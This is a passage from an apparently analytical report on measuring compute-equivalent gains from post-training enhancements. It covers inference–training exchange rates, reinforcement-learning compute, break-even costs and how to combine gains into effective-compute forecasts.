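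The gain can still rank techniques tested on the same baseline when the matching pretraining run is impossible, since the technique with the higher score still has the higher gain. But it can't be read as money saved, because nobody could have bought the same improvement with more pretraining. A report can make this clear by giving C′ in FLOP next to the gain, along with the number of tokens it implies.

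### The missing baseline of 2025 and 2026

For recent frontier models, outsiders often lack the base model's score, its training compute, or both, because developers usually release only the post-trained model and seldom publish compute figures. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known, even though Epoch estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth may have paused, or developers may have kept larger runs secret.

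Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval when a company discloses too little for a precise estimate. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These totals help researchers study the industry, but they don't give C for any single model.

A model's version number no longer reliably indicates its training compute either. Until recently, each whole-number generation of GPT took around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 broke this pattern. It used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI finding reported by Transformer. GPT-5 also had reasoning training, so a curve of score against pretraining compute that included both models could slope downwards. The gain would then be undefined for a reason unrelated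 to pretraining.

Calculating a lower bound on the gain requires compute figures, which developers do not always publish. On AidanBench, a test of creative answers to open questions, Epoch AI notes that o1 outperformed GPT-4.5, which lacks reasoning training and probably used more compute. The gain from reasoning training should therefore be greater than the ratio of GPT-4.5's compute to that of o1's base model, but OpenAI has published neither figure.

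### When later training outgrows pretraining

The original definition leaves out the compute used by the enhancement. This omission mattered little while fine-tuning took less than 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. That was still true of DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours and whose post-training took 5,000, about 0.2 per cent of the total.

Reasoning training has since grown quickly. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Palazzolo reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Transformer says the cost of effective post-training is becoming comparable to that of pretraining, and cites Epoch AI's view that such growth probably can't continue for much more than a year.

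Cursor says that 85 per cent of the compute for Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026, went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, this later training used about 5.7 times as much compute as the original model. If an enhancement with a gain of 5 needed that much, the total would be 6.7 times the base model's compute, and pretraining a larger model would have reached the same score with only 5 times. The comparison is different for Cursor itself, because Moonshot had already done the pretraining.

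The figure of 85 per cent comes from a product page that doesn't give the unit. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. If Cursor counted chip-hours and all the later training was reinforcement learning, that training's share of the FLOP would be about 74 per cent, using the midpoints of those ranges.

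Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further on text that was mostly code, fine-tuning it briefly on programming tasks, and then applying reinforcement learning. The first stage was continued pretraining, which makes it hard to say where the base model ends. Under the definition of CEG, this stage is an enhancement, because the baseline allows only more of the general pretraining mix. Someone studying reinforcement learning alone would instead start from the model after the first two stages.

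The stages also affect one another. Cursor trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same kind of fine-tuning and an identical run of reinforcement learning. The versions with a lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. The measured gain from reinforcement learning may therefore depend on how much continued pretraining came before it.

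A model that has only been pretrained may already have seen reasoning examples, as the section on public data explained. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), for example, deliberately adds reasoning examples to the pretraining data of 8-billion-parameter models, then fine-tunes the models on 4.8 million more.

### Bounds, reference models and open families

When compute figures are uncertain, a safe lower bound divides the lowest plausible compute for the large unenhanced model by the highest plausible compute for the small enhanced one. If the estimates are 1 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the large model and 2 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the small one, the geometric midpoints give a ratio of about 6, but the safe bound is only 2. Bounds this loose can still show that an enhancement has some value, but they rarely show which of two good techniques is better.

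Another remedy is to use the scores of minimally post-trained models as the baseline. A developer could give base models of several sizes the same brief fine-tuning, just enough for them to follow instructions and answer in the right format. The gain would then exclude the benefit of learning the format. This requires access to the base models, so for closed models it depends on the developer.

A reference model must be fine-tuned on a fixed, published set of examples that contain no worked reasoning. Low cost alone doesn't make post-training "minimal", because DeepSeek-V3's post-training was very cheap but partly used the outputs of a reasoning model.

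When a model family's base models are released, outsiders can do the work themselves, as Tan and colleagues did with seven sizes of Qwen2.5. Released base models can also help explain gains in commercial products. Composer 2 and 2.5 start from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, so differences between base models can't explain the rise from 52.2 to 63.2 per cent on Cursor's own programming benchmark. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the progress to new learning methods, harder practice tasks and more training, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks.

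But one checkpoint isn't enough to draw a baseline curve. If unenhanced models improved by 10 points on that benchmark per order of magnitude of training compute, the 11-point rise would be a compute-equivalent gain of about 13x, and if they improved by 20 points it would be about 3.5x. Without comparable Kimi models of other sizes, 11 points is the most precise result available.

The cleanest solution is to train a family of models from scratch and record the compute used at every stage. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does this with small models, dividing each total compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning in different ways. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. For larger models, further reinforcement learning hardly changed the fraction of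 problems solved within 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it, so more pretraining could be a better use of the same compute.

In a family like this, the models without reinforcement learning form the baseline, and it is known which model each one came from and how much compute it used. The drawback is that the models are small. A model with 20 million parameters is about 20,000 times smaller than the largest Llama 3, and gains can change a good deal over a much narrower range of sizes than that.

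## Inference costs and the exchange rate with training compute

Many enhancements raise the score by having the model write more tokens or make more attempts. Compute-equivalent gain leaves out this extra inference compute, so a technique that uses a lot of it can appear to use almost none. Toolformer and the verifier for mathematics problems have similar gains, for example, but only the verifier multiplies the compute needed for each answer by about 200.

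Villalobos and Atkinson cite a finding that inference took about 60 per cent of the machine-learning compute in Google's data centres during three sample weeks between 2019 and 2021. If a developer with that share of inference used ten times as much compute for every answer, its total compute would rise more than sixfold.

### Curves of equal score

Suppose unenhanced scores rise by 20 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, as in the invented example from earlier sections. Suppose also that they rise by 10 points whenever the model writes ten times as many tokens per answer. A model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 40 per cent at the ordinary length, and there are several ways to reach 60:

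| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ordinary length | 60 |
| 3.2 × 10²³ | 10 times as many | 60 |
| 10²³ | 100 times as many | 60 |

These points lie on a line, called a curve of equal score, when training compute and inference compute are plotted against each other on logarithmic axes. The line's slope gives the exchange rate, which is how much inference compute must increase to raise the score as much as a given increase in training compute would. Here, using 100 times the tokens raises the score as much as using 10 times the training compute.

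Write b for the points added by a tenfold increase in training compute, b_I for the points added by a tenfold increase in tokens, and m for the multiple of tokens used. The exchange rate r, in orders of magnitude, and the gain are then

r = b / b_I, and CEG = m^(1/r)

In the example, r is 2, so using ten times as many tokens gives a gain of 3.2, and using a hundred times as many gives a gain of 10. Real curves bend, and they stop at the point where more inference no longer helps.

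The exchange rate also depends on whether inference is counted in tokens or in FLOP. The number of parameters in a compute-optimal model grows with the square root of its training compute, so a model with ten times the training compute uses about 3.2 times as much compute per token. The model in the last row of the table writes 100 times as many tokens as the one in the first row, but uses only about 32 times as many FLOP per answer.

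An estimate from MIRI compares two models whose training compute differs by about a factor of ten. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the smaller model needed 1.6 million tokens and the larger 111,300. MIRI describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14, or about 1.2 orders. If both models were compute-optimal, the ratio in FLOP would be only about 4.5, because the smaller model would use less compute per token.

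### From a board game to language models

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured an exchange rate between training and inference compute for Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, which trains a neural network by having it play against itself. Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations, and a larger tree takes more inference compute.

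Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots, and rated them by having them play each other. All the models trained with a search of 64 positions. On the largest board, he then varied the search from 1 position to 512 and looked for combinations of training and search that played equally well. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the inference compute needed for the same level of play by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position.

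The result surprised Jones, who had thought of inference compute as much cheaper than training compute. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

Villalobos and Atkinson extended the Hex experiment and found that the exchange rate between training and inference compute depends on how well the players play. Among weak players, it took about 40 times more inference to replace a tenfold increase in training. Among strong players, about 13 times more inference could replace 40 times more training. At perfect play there is no tradeoff, because a single combination minimizes both training and inference.

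They also estimated how far other techniques can move compute between training and inference. The table converts their orders of magnitude into multiples.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Limit of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times | 5 times | Can only save inference compute |
| Tree search in Hex | 40 times | 40 times | Vanishes at perfect play |
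| Pruning | About 10 times | About 10 times | Can only save inference compute |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Extrapolated well beyond the data |
| Repeated sampling, few answers submitted | 10 times | 28 times | Score levels off as samples increase |

Two of these techniques use more training compute to reduce inference compute. Pruning repeatedly removes the parameters with the smallest values and retrains the rest. Removing a fifth of the parameters each round until a tenth remain takes about 4.5 times the original training compute and cuts inference compute tenfold. The evidence comes from image models, and Villalobos and Atkinson suspect that the largest ones benefited from pruning partly because they were overfitted.

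The other technique is to train a small model well past the compute-optimal point. Developers have since gone far beyond that point. According to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), Qwen2-0.5B was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the Chinchilla recommendation for its size. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes model size, training tokens and the number of samples per question together under one total budget. When the compute used for sampling is included, the best choice shifts heavily towards small, overtrained models, and this remains true after post-training.

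For repeated sampling, the trade-off between inference and training compute depends on how the answers are checked. If a program can test every attempt, as with code, one success among a million attempts is enough. If the model can submit only ten attempts, it has to choose them well, and extra samples soon stop helping. The millionfold range for automatic checking comes from AlphaCode data extrapolated over twice the range of the fit. Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in it, partly because Minerva's scores on mathematics levelled off even when any correct attempt counted.

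They give no range for chain-of-thought prompting because a developer usually either uses it or doesn't, so there is no curve to fit. For most language tasks, they generally expect that 10 to 100 times more inference compute can replace a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. Combining techniques can extend the range to two or three orders of magnitude, but only if the techniques work in different ways. Pruning and overtraining, for example, both shrink the model, so they probably don't combine well.

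### A small model that thinks longer against a larger one

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether a fixed total of compute is better spent on a larger model or on more inference with a smaller one. Let X be the smaller model's pretraining compute and Y the compute for all the answers it will ever give. A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same data, multiplies both by M. For the same total, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by k:

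X + k × Y = M × (X + Y), so k = M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

R is the number of tokens the model will generate in its lifetime, at the ordinary answer length, divided by the number it was pretrained on. The 3 appears because training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference takes 2.

The larger model in the experiment had about 14 times as many parameters as the smaller one. If the models will generate few tokens (R = 0.16), the smaller one can use about 260 times its ordinary inference compute. The multiple falls to about 63 at R = 0.79 and 16 at R = 22. A heavily used small model has much less extra compute available for long answers, because most of the larger model's extra compute also goes to inference.

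Snell and colleagues tested this on 500 MATH problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it either to revise its own answers or to judge the steps of a solution, so that a search could follow the promising ones. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best way to use inference compute at each level.

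On easy and intermediate problems, the smaller model with extra inference often did better than the larger one, especially when R was low. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model was the better use of compute. The larger model also usually did better when R was high, except on easy problems. The same technique therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 14 on some problems in the test and hardly more than 1 on others.

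The comparison somewhat favours the smaller model, because the larger one gave a single answer with no extra inference and had more parameters but no more training data. Snell and colleagues also left out the compute used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem. They acknowledge this and say a practical system would need a method that uses less compute.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports an even larger mismatch, in which a 1-billion-parameter model with extra inference beat a 405-billion-parameter model on a 500-problem MATH test. The best strategy again depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem, so the ratio of 405 is weak evidence about other tasks.

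### Budgets of millions of tokens

Newer models can work on a task for far longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the model summarized it and continued from the summary. It could also submit an answer, then revise it or try something else.

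The table shows the average improvement for six models when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the largest budget tested. The last column gives the average improvement per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Improvement (points) | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
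| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues group TerminalBench with SWE-Bench Pro as tests on which models improve little beyond the usual budget, although the TerminalBench budget rose by only 37 per cent and all six models were still improving at the limit. The evidence that more tokens don't help is much clearer for HealthBench, where a 600-fold increase added almost nothing to scores. The FrontierMath average is imprecise because the sample had only twelve problems and the improvement varied widely between models.

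The exchange rate probably also changes between generations of models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving with larger budgets. With enough tokens, newer models also solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A rate measured on PaLM 2, which gained little from extra inference on hard problems, is therefore a poor guide to current models.

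However, repeated sampling seems to be losing some of its value. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together had the same budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Using ten attempts raised the average score from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 62.5 to 65 per cent on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did better with one long attempt.

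These scores are higher than an ordinary user would get, because a task counted as solved if any submission was correct. In half the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. But the experiment used one simple scaffold, and a better one might score higher with the same number of tokens.

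The study measures b_I, the benefit of more inference, but not b, the benefit of more pretraining. The commercial models it tested have undisclosed training compute, so its results can't be converted into an exchange rate or a compute-equivalent gain. The 11.7 points would be a gain of about 15 if unenhanced models improved by 10 points on FrontierMath with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but about 4 if they improved by 20 points.

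### Ord and Epoch AI on reinforcement learning

Reasoning models have extra training and also write longer answers, so it is hard to tell which produced the improvement. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord attributes most of it to the longer answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores are plotted against the number of tokens written, they follow a clear line, and its likely base model falls only slightly below that line. The reasoning training therefore added little at the same length, and helped mostly by teaching the model to use chains of thought about 30 times longer.

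Epoch AI's split, described in the section on curve fitting, was roughly equal because Epoch AI counted the longer answers written without extended thinking as an effect of training.

Ord then considers the gains from more reinforcement learning. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. The reinforcement-learning line is roughly half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 per cent by reinforcement learning alone would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the compute.

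OpenAI's later charts fit this pattern. The AIME score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent as reinforcement learning increased by four orders of magnitude from o1 to o3. o3 had about ten times as much of this training as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, as the rule predicts.

Scaling up reinforcement learning took little extra compute while it started from a low base. In Ord's illustration, raising it tenfold from 1 per cent of pretraining compute adds only about 9 per cent to total training compute, whereas making answers three times as long would have tripled the compute needed to run the model. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord expects further gains to come mostly from longer answers, which take more compute every time someone uses the model.

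Ord also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, and this step is weaker. He uses Jones and Villalobos and Atkinson to equate a 100-fold increase in pretraining with roughly a 1,000-fold increase in inference, and therefore with a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. But Jones's own rate is a 15-fold increase in inference for each 10-fold increase in training. This gives only a 225-fold increase in inference, which by Ord's rule corresponds to about a 50,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Both sources also predate reasoning models, and Jones studied a board game.

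In its reply, Epoch AI agrees that more inference is often a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning for tasks the model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning opens up harder tasks largely by making longer outputs useful. It disagrees about how long inference costs stay high. To score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

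Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given task falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year because of better small models, shorter reasoning, more efficient software and cheaper chips. At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI warns that the trend may partly reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use, and that it could slow down.

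Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000, because it rests on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord's November 2025 version partly addresses this by reproducing a chart that labels the relative amounts of compute, but this doesn't resolve the objection that better methods change the slope. In experiments Epoch AI cites, one reinforcement-learning method improved more than twice as steeply as another, though at much smaller scales. If OpenAI's line became twice as steep, a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute would improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and the 10,000 would fall to 100.

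The two sides' evidence is mostly compatible. Ord's charts are reasonable evidence of how training compute traded off against inference compute in OpenAI's early reasoning models on competition mathematics, but they don't establish a general law. Epoch AI's figures show that a given score soon becomes cheaper to reach, which doesn't help someone who needs the best available score today. The figures also combine the effects of better models and cheaper hardware, so they don't measure the exchange rate between training and inference compute. Reports of compute-equivalent gain should state the date and model for any inference cost, since the length and price of an answer both change quickly.

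Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that some of the growth in inference costs comes from models taking on larger tasks, rather than thinking longer about the same task. Larger tasks would also cost more if a person did them. He expects a model's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, then much faster as the task approaches the limit of the model's ability. An exchange rate should therefore compare scores on a fixed set of tasks.

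### When the larger model becomes cheaper

A developer can use an enhancement's gain and inference compute to decide between the enhancement and a larger model. For example, a compute-optimal model with 91 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter (about 1.8 trillion tokens), takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An enhancement might have a gain of 9 and make the model write 10 times as many tokens, similar to the survey's estimate for chain-of-thought prompting.

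The matching unenhanced model takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It has three times as many parameters, about 273 billion, so each token costs three times as much:

| | Enhanced small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Compute per token written (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Tokens written per token of an ordinary answer | 10 | 1 |
| Compute per token of an ordinary answer (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10¹² | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |

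The larger model takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP more to train but saves about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP per answer token, counting tokens at the answer's length without the enhancement. It therefore uses less total compute after about 6 × 10¹² answer tokens. If the developer has already trained the small model, that compute has been used either way, so the figure rises to about 7 × 10¹².

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites an older statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. A service of that size would break even in about two months. A safety evaluator who asks 1,000 questions, each with an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens, would generate only a million such tokens, so for that purpose the enhancement takes millions of times less compute than training the larger model.

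For compute-optimal models in general, with D pretraining tokens for the small model, the break-even number of answer tokens A is

A = 3 × D × (CEG − 1) / (m − √CEG)

If m is no greater than the square root of the gain, each of the larger model's answers uses at least as much compute as an enhanced one, so the larger model never uses less compute overall. With a gain of 9, this happens when the enhancement multiplies the number of tokens by 3 or less. With the verifier's gain of 26 and 200 times the inference compute, the break-even point for the same small model would be only about 0.7 trillion tokens.

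The calculation leaves out the compute used to read the question. If a question has 1,000 tokens and the ordinary answer has 100, writing ten times as much raises the total from 1,100 to 2,000, which is less than double. The enhanced small model would then use less compute than the larger model however many people used it. A developer who expects heavy use could shift the balance the other way by training a smaller model than the compute-optimal one on more data.

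Epoch AI finds that a developer who can freely trade training compute for inference compute should use similar amounts for training and total inference. Suppose training uses 1 unit and inference uses 100, and a tenfold increase in one can replace a tenfold increase in the other. Using 10 units for each gives the same performance with 20 units in total instead of 101. If one order of magnitude of training compute replaces two orders of magnitude of inference compute, the best split is two thirds for training and one third for inference. These splits apply only while the developer can still make the trade. A developer that has already used every way of saving inference compute may have to use most of its compute on inference.

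### Reporting a gain for each budget

When an enhancement can use more or less inference, it has a curve of gains instead of a single one. Writing p*(m) for the enhanced score with m times the ordinary inference compute,

CEG(m) = f⁻¹(p*(m)) / C

In the invented example at the start of this section, the gain is 3.2 at ten times the tokens and 10 at a hundred times. If the score stopped rising there, a thousand times the tokens would still give a gain of 10. If a paper reported only "a gain of 10", readers could not tell whether it took a hundred or a thousand times the tokens, or that ten times would have given a gain of 3.2.

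A useful report gives the score and the gain at several budgets spaced by equal multiples, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 times the base model's inference compute. It counts all the compute the method uses, including discarded attempts and processing the verifier's input, in both tokens and FLOP. As McFadyen and colleagues recommend, it should also specify whether the model used the budget in one long attempt or several short ones, and whether it received feedback on its answers. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the report should give the gain there as a lower bound.

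The baseline needs a stated budget as well. In the break-even example, the larger model could write three ordinary answers for less compute than one enhanced answer. If a majority vote among them raised its score, a smaller model could match the enhancement, and the gain at equal inference compute would be less than 9.

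## Whether enhancement gains can be added to effective compute

Effective compute, or training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, puts models trained with different methods on one scale. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that need a tenth of the compute that 2020 methods needed for the same result. On a scale fixed to 2020 methods, the model has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP. With a for the algorithmic factor,

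E = C × a, so log₁₀E = log₁₀C + log₁₀a

Gains from more compute and better algorithms multiply, so their logarithms add. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, assumes that the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year between about 2018 and May 2024, and that better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold a year. Together, these gains increase effective compute about 12-fold a year, or 1.07 orders of magnitude.

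Compute-equivalent gain is also a multiple of training compute, so it seems natural to include it as a third factor. The same footnote does this, multiplying by another 3 a year for post-training enhancements, which it calls an informal estimate, and gets total growth of 35-fold a year. Over four years, the extra factor raises total growth from about 19,000-fold to about 1.5 million-fold, so a forecaster needs to know whether the multiplication is valid.

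### When the factors multiply

Let f be the baseline curve on one benchmark for models trained with the old methods. Suppose the new methods make a model as good as an old one with a times the compute, and an enhancement has a gain of g over unenhanced models trained with the new methods. The enhanced score is then

p* = f(a × g × C), so log₁₀E = log₁₀C + log₁₀a + log₁₀g

This holds only if a and g refer to the same benchmark and neither changes with scale. g must also be measured on the new models and exclude any post-training gains that a already includes. Suppose a chat model needs 50 times less compute than one released two years earlier to reach the same score, and a factor of 5 comes from better post-training. Multiplying 50 by another 5 for enhancements would give 250 and count the post-training improvement twice.

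The same error can occur with physical compute. In the example based on Cursor's figures, later training brought the total to 6.7 times the base model's compute. If that training has a gain of 5, the finished model performs like an unenhanced one with 5 times the base model's compute. A forecaster who multiplies the total compute by the gain would credit the finished model with about 33 times the base model's compute.

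Combining two enhancements, A and B, requires the gain of B over models that already use A. Writing this as g_B|A, the combined gain is

CEG(A and B) = g_B|A × g_A(g_B|A × C)

B makes a model with A as good as a larger model with A, so the combined gain is B's gain multiplied by A's gain for that larger model. In the curves fitted to Ruan and colleagues' data, chain-of-thought prompting has a gain of 71 for the largest Llama-2, and self-consistency has a further gain of 1.29 over chain-of-thought prompting. At 1.29 times the compute, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting is 89, and 89 × 1.29 is 115, the combined gain found earlier. Multiplying 71 by 1.29 gives only 92.

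Papers often test each technique only against a plain baseline, so they don't show how much two techniques overlap. For example, a calculator might correct 10 of a model's answers on a 100-question test and a verifier might correct 12, with 8 answers corrected by both. If unenhanced scores rise 20 points with every tenfold increase in compute, the separate compute-equivalent gains are 3.2 and 4.0, and their product is about 13. But together the two techniques correct only 14 answers, a gain of 5.

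The product can also be too low. For example, a search tool may add little until a scaffold lets the model store what it finds. Davidson and colleagues expect researchers to keep combining enhancements in new ways, but they leave open how much total improvement this can provide.

### Loss and benchmark scores

Researchers often measure improvements in pretraining by their effect on loss. If a new optimiser lowers a model's loss as much as doubling the compute would, and benchmark scores depend only on loss, the optimiser is worth a factor of 2 in compute on every benchmark. The assumption that scores depend only on loss is only approximately true, because how loss relates to scores changes with the training data. For example, a better data mix may be worth a factor of 5 in compute on code questions but give no gain on history questions.

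A new prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model's loss on a fixed collection of text stays the same, and the prompt's gain measured on loss is 1. The prompt does change how well a model with a given loss does on a task, and this effect varies from task to task. The table shows a hypothetical model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Its pretraining factor is 3, and the prompting method applied to it has a different gain on each test.

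| Measured on | Pretraining factor | Gain from prompting | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 3 | 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Common-sense questions | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Mathematics problems | 3 | 9 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

All three figures are correct, but none is the model's effective compute in general. A forecaster who uses the 9 in an overall trend claims that the prompt made the model better at everything, as nine times the pretraining compute would have.

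One way around this is to fix a set of tests and their weights in advance. In 2025, Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of data relevant to dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science, to track effective compute during pretraining, though it called the method an open research question. The same approach could include enhancements, but the total would then depend on the weights.

### Discounting for overlap

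Lifland and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to combine published gains into one figure. They estimated a total gain from each of the survey's five kinds of enhancement on the hypothetical "average task" described earlier.

Within each kind, they raise a new technique's gain to a "composability" exponent before multiplying it into the running total. An exponent of 1 means the gain multiplies fully, and 0 means the technique adds nothing. For tools, they start with a gain of 8 for WebGPT's browsing. Retrieval from a database has a gain of 2, but it does much the same job as browsing, so they give it an exponent of 0.2 and the total rises only to 9. Toolformer, with a gain of 7 and an exponent of 0.3, brings the total to 16.

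By October 2023, the totals were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. Plain multiplication would give about 860 million. Lifland and colleagues instead sort the totals from highest to lowest and discount each one more than the last, using powers of 0.6:

169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 45,000

The best-fitting line through their totals rises by 1 order of magnitude a year. They also give the slope for three other exponents that they consider defensible. The combined gains below come from applying each exponent to the five totals.

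| Exponent | Combined gain by October 2023 | Trend (orders of magnitude a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 1,200 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | About 5,700 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | About 45,000 | 1 |
| 0.8 | About 2.4 million | 1.6 |

The same published results therefore support combined gains that differ by a factor of 2,000. Lifland and colleagues chose a constant of 0.6 by weighing arguments on both sides and checking whether a few combinations looked about right. They call this value arbitrary and ask readers not to take the trend too seriously.

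The rule also limits the combined gain to the largest total raised to the power of 2.5, however many other kinds of enhancement people invent, because the exponents (1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on) never add up to more than 2.5. Diminishing returns are plausible, but here they are an assumption of the formula rather than a measured result. The result also depends on how the techniques are grouped, since splitting one kind into two would change the exponents.

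The total of 169 for data looks like a mistake. The running total rises from 30 to 134 when Lifland and colleagues add a technique they assign an exponent of 0, which should have left it unchanged. Without that jump, the data total would be about 38 and the combined gain about 19,000.

They follow the exact formula more closely for verifiers. They multiply the ordinary verifier's gain of 20 by the full gain of 5 for process supervision, because the baseline in that experiment already used a verifier. But the gain of 20 was measured with a small GPT-3 model on school mathematics, and the gain of 5 with a much larger model on competition problems. The formula requires both gains to be measured on the same test, and the verifier's gain to be measured at the larger scale.

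Combining enhancements also increases inference compute. Lifland and colleagues define an enhancement as something that costs at most 10 per cent as much as the original training and multiplies inference costs by at most 100, but their table lists inference multipliers of about 160 for LATS and 200 for the verifier. Using a verifier to choose among 100 complete LATS runs could multiply inference compute by tens of thousands. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that rising compute use inflates their trend, but expect the enhancements they missed to roughly offset this.

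### The few combinations with data

Lifland and colleagues found one case in which the gains multiplied fully. On HotpotQA, they estimate a gain of 4 for ReAct, about 400 for LATS and about 1,850 for the two together, slightly more than the 1,600 they would get by multiplying the separate gains. This surprised them, because they had thought LATS made ReAct more or less redundant.

The calculation uses a baseline on which score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so multiplying compute-equivalent gains is the same as adding percentage points. ReAct added 9 points and LATS added 39, a total of 48, and the two combined added 49. The gains would therefore multiply almost exactly whatever the slope of the line. But points can't keep adding up as scores approach 100 per cent, and Lifland and colleagues note that HotpotQA may suit scaffolds unusually well because its questions take several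 steps.

It is also unclear what the 39 points measure. Lifland and colleagues treat them as the effect of LATS alone, but Davidson and colleagues got the same number by comparing LATS with ReAct. Lifland and colleagues say they may have misread the results.

For Minerva, adding majority voting to fine-tuning multiplied the gain by 1.2 on GSM8K and by 2.4 on MMLU-STEM. Lifland and colleagues found factors of about 1.4 to 2 for voting with other Google models, so the GSM8K factor is below their range and the MMLU-STEM factor is above it. These figures are weak evidence because they come from different models and fitted lines, but they don't support a single exponent.

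A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Lifland and colleagues suggest running a fixed base model on several benchmarks with every combination of enhancements. Five enhancements that can be switched on or off make 32 combinations. Testing unenhanced models of several sizes as well would provide the baseline for converting the scores into gains. Lifland and colleagues were surprised to find so little published research of this kind.

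### One scale or two

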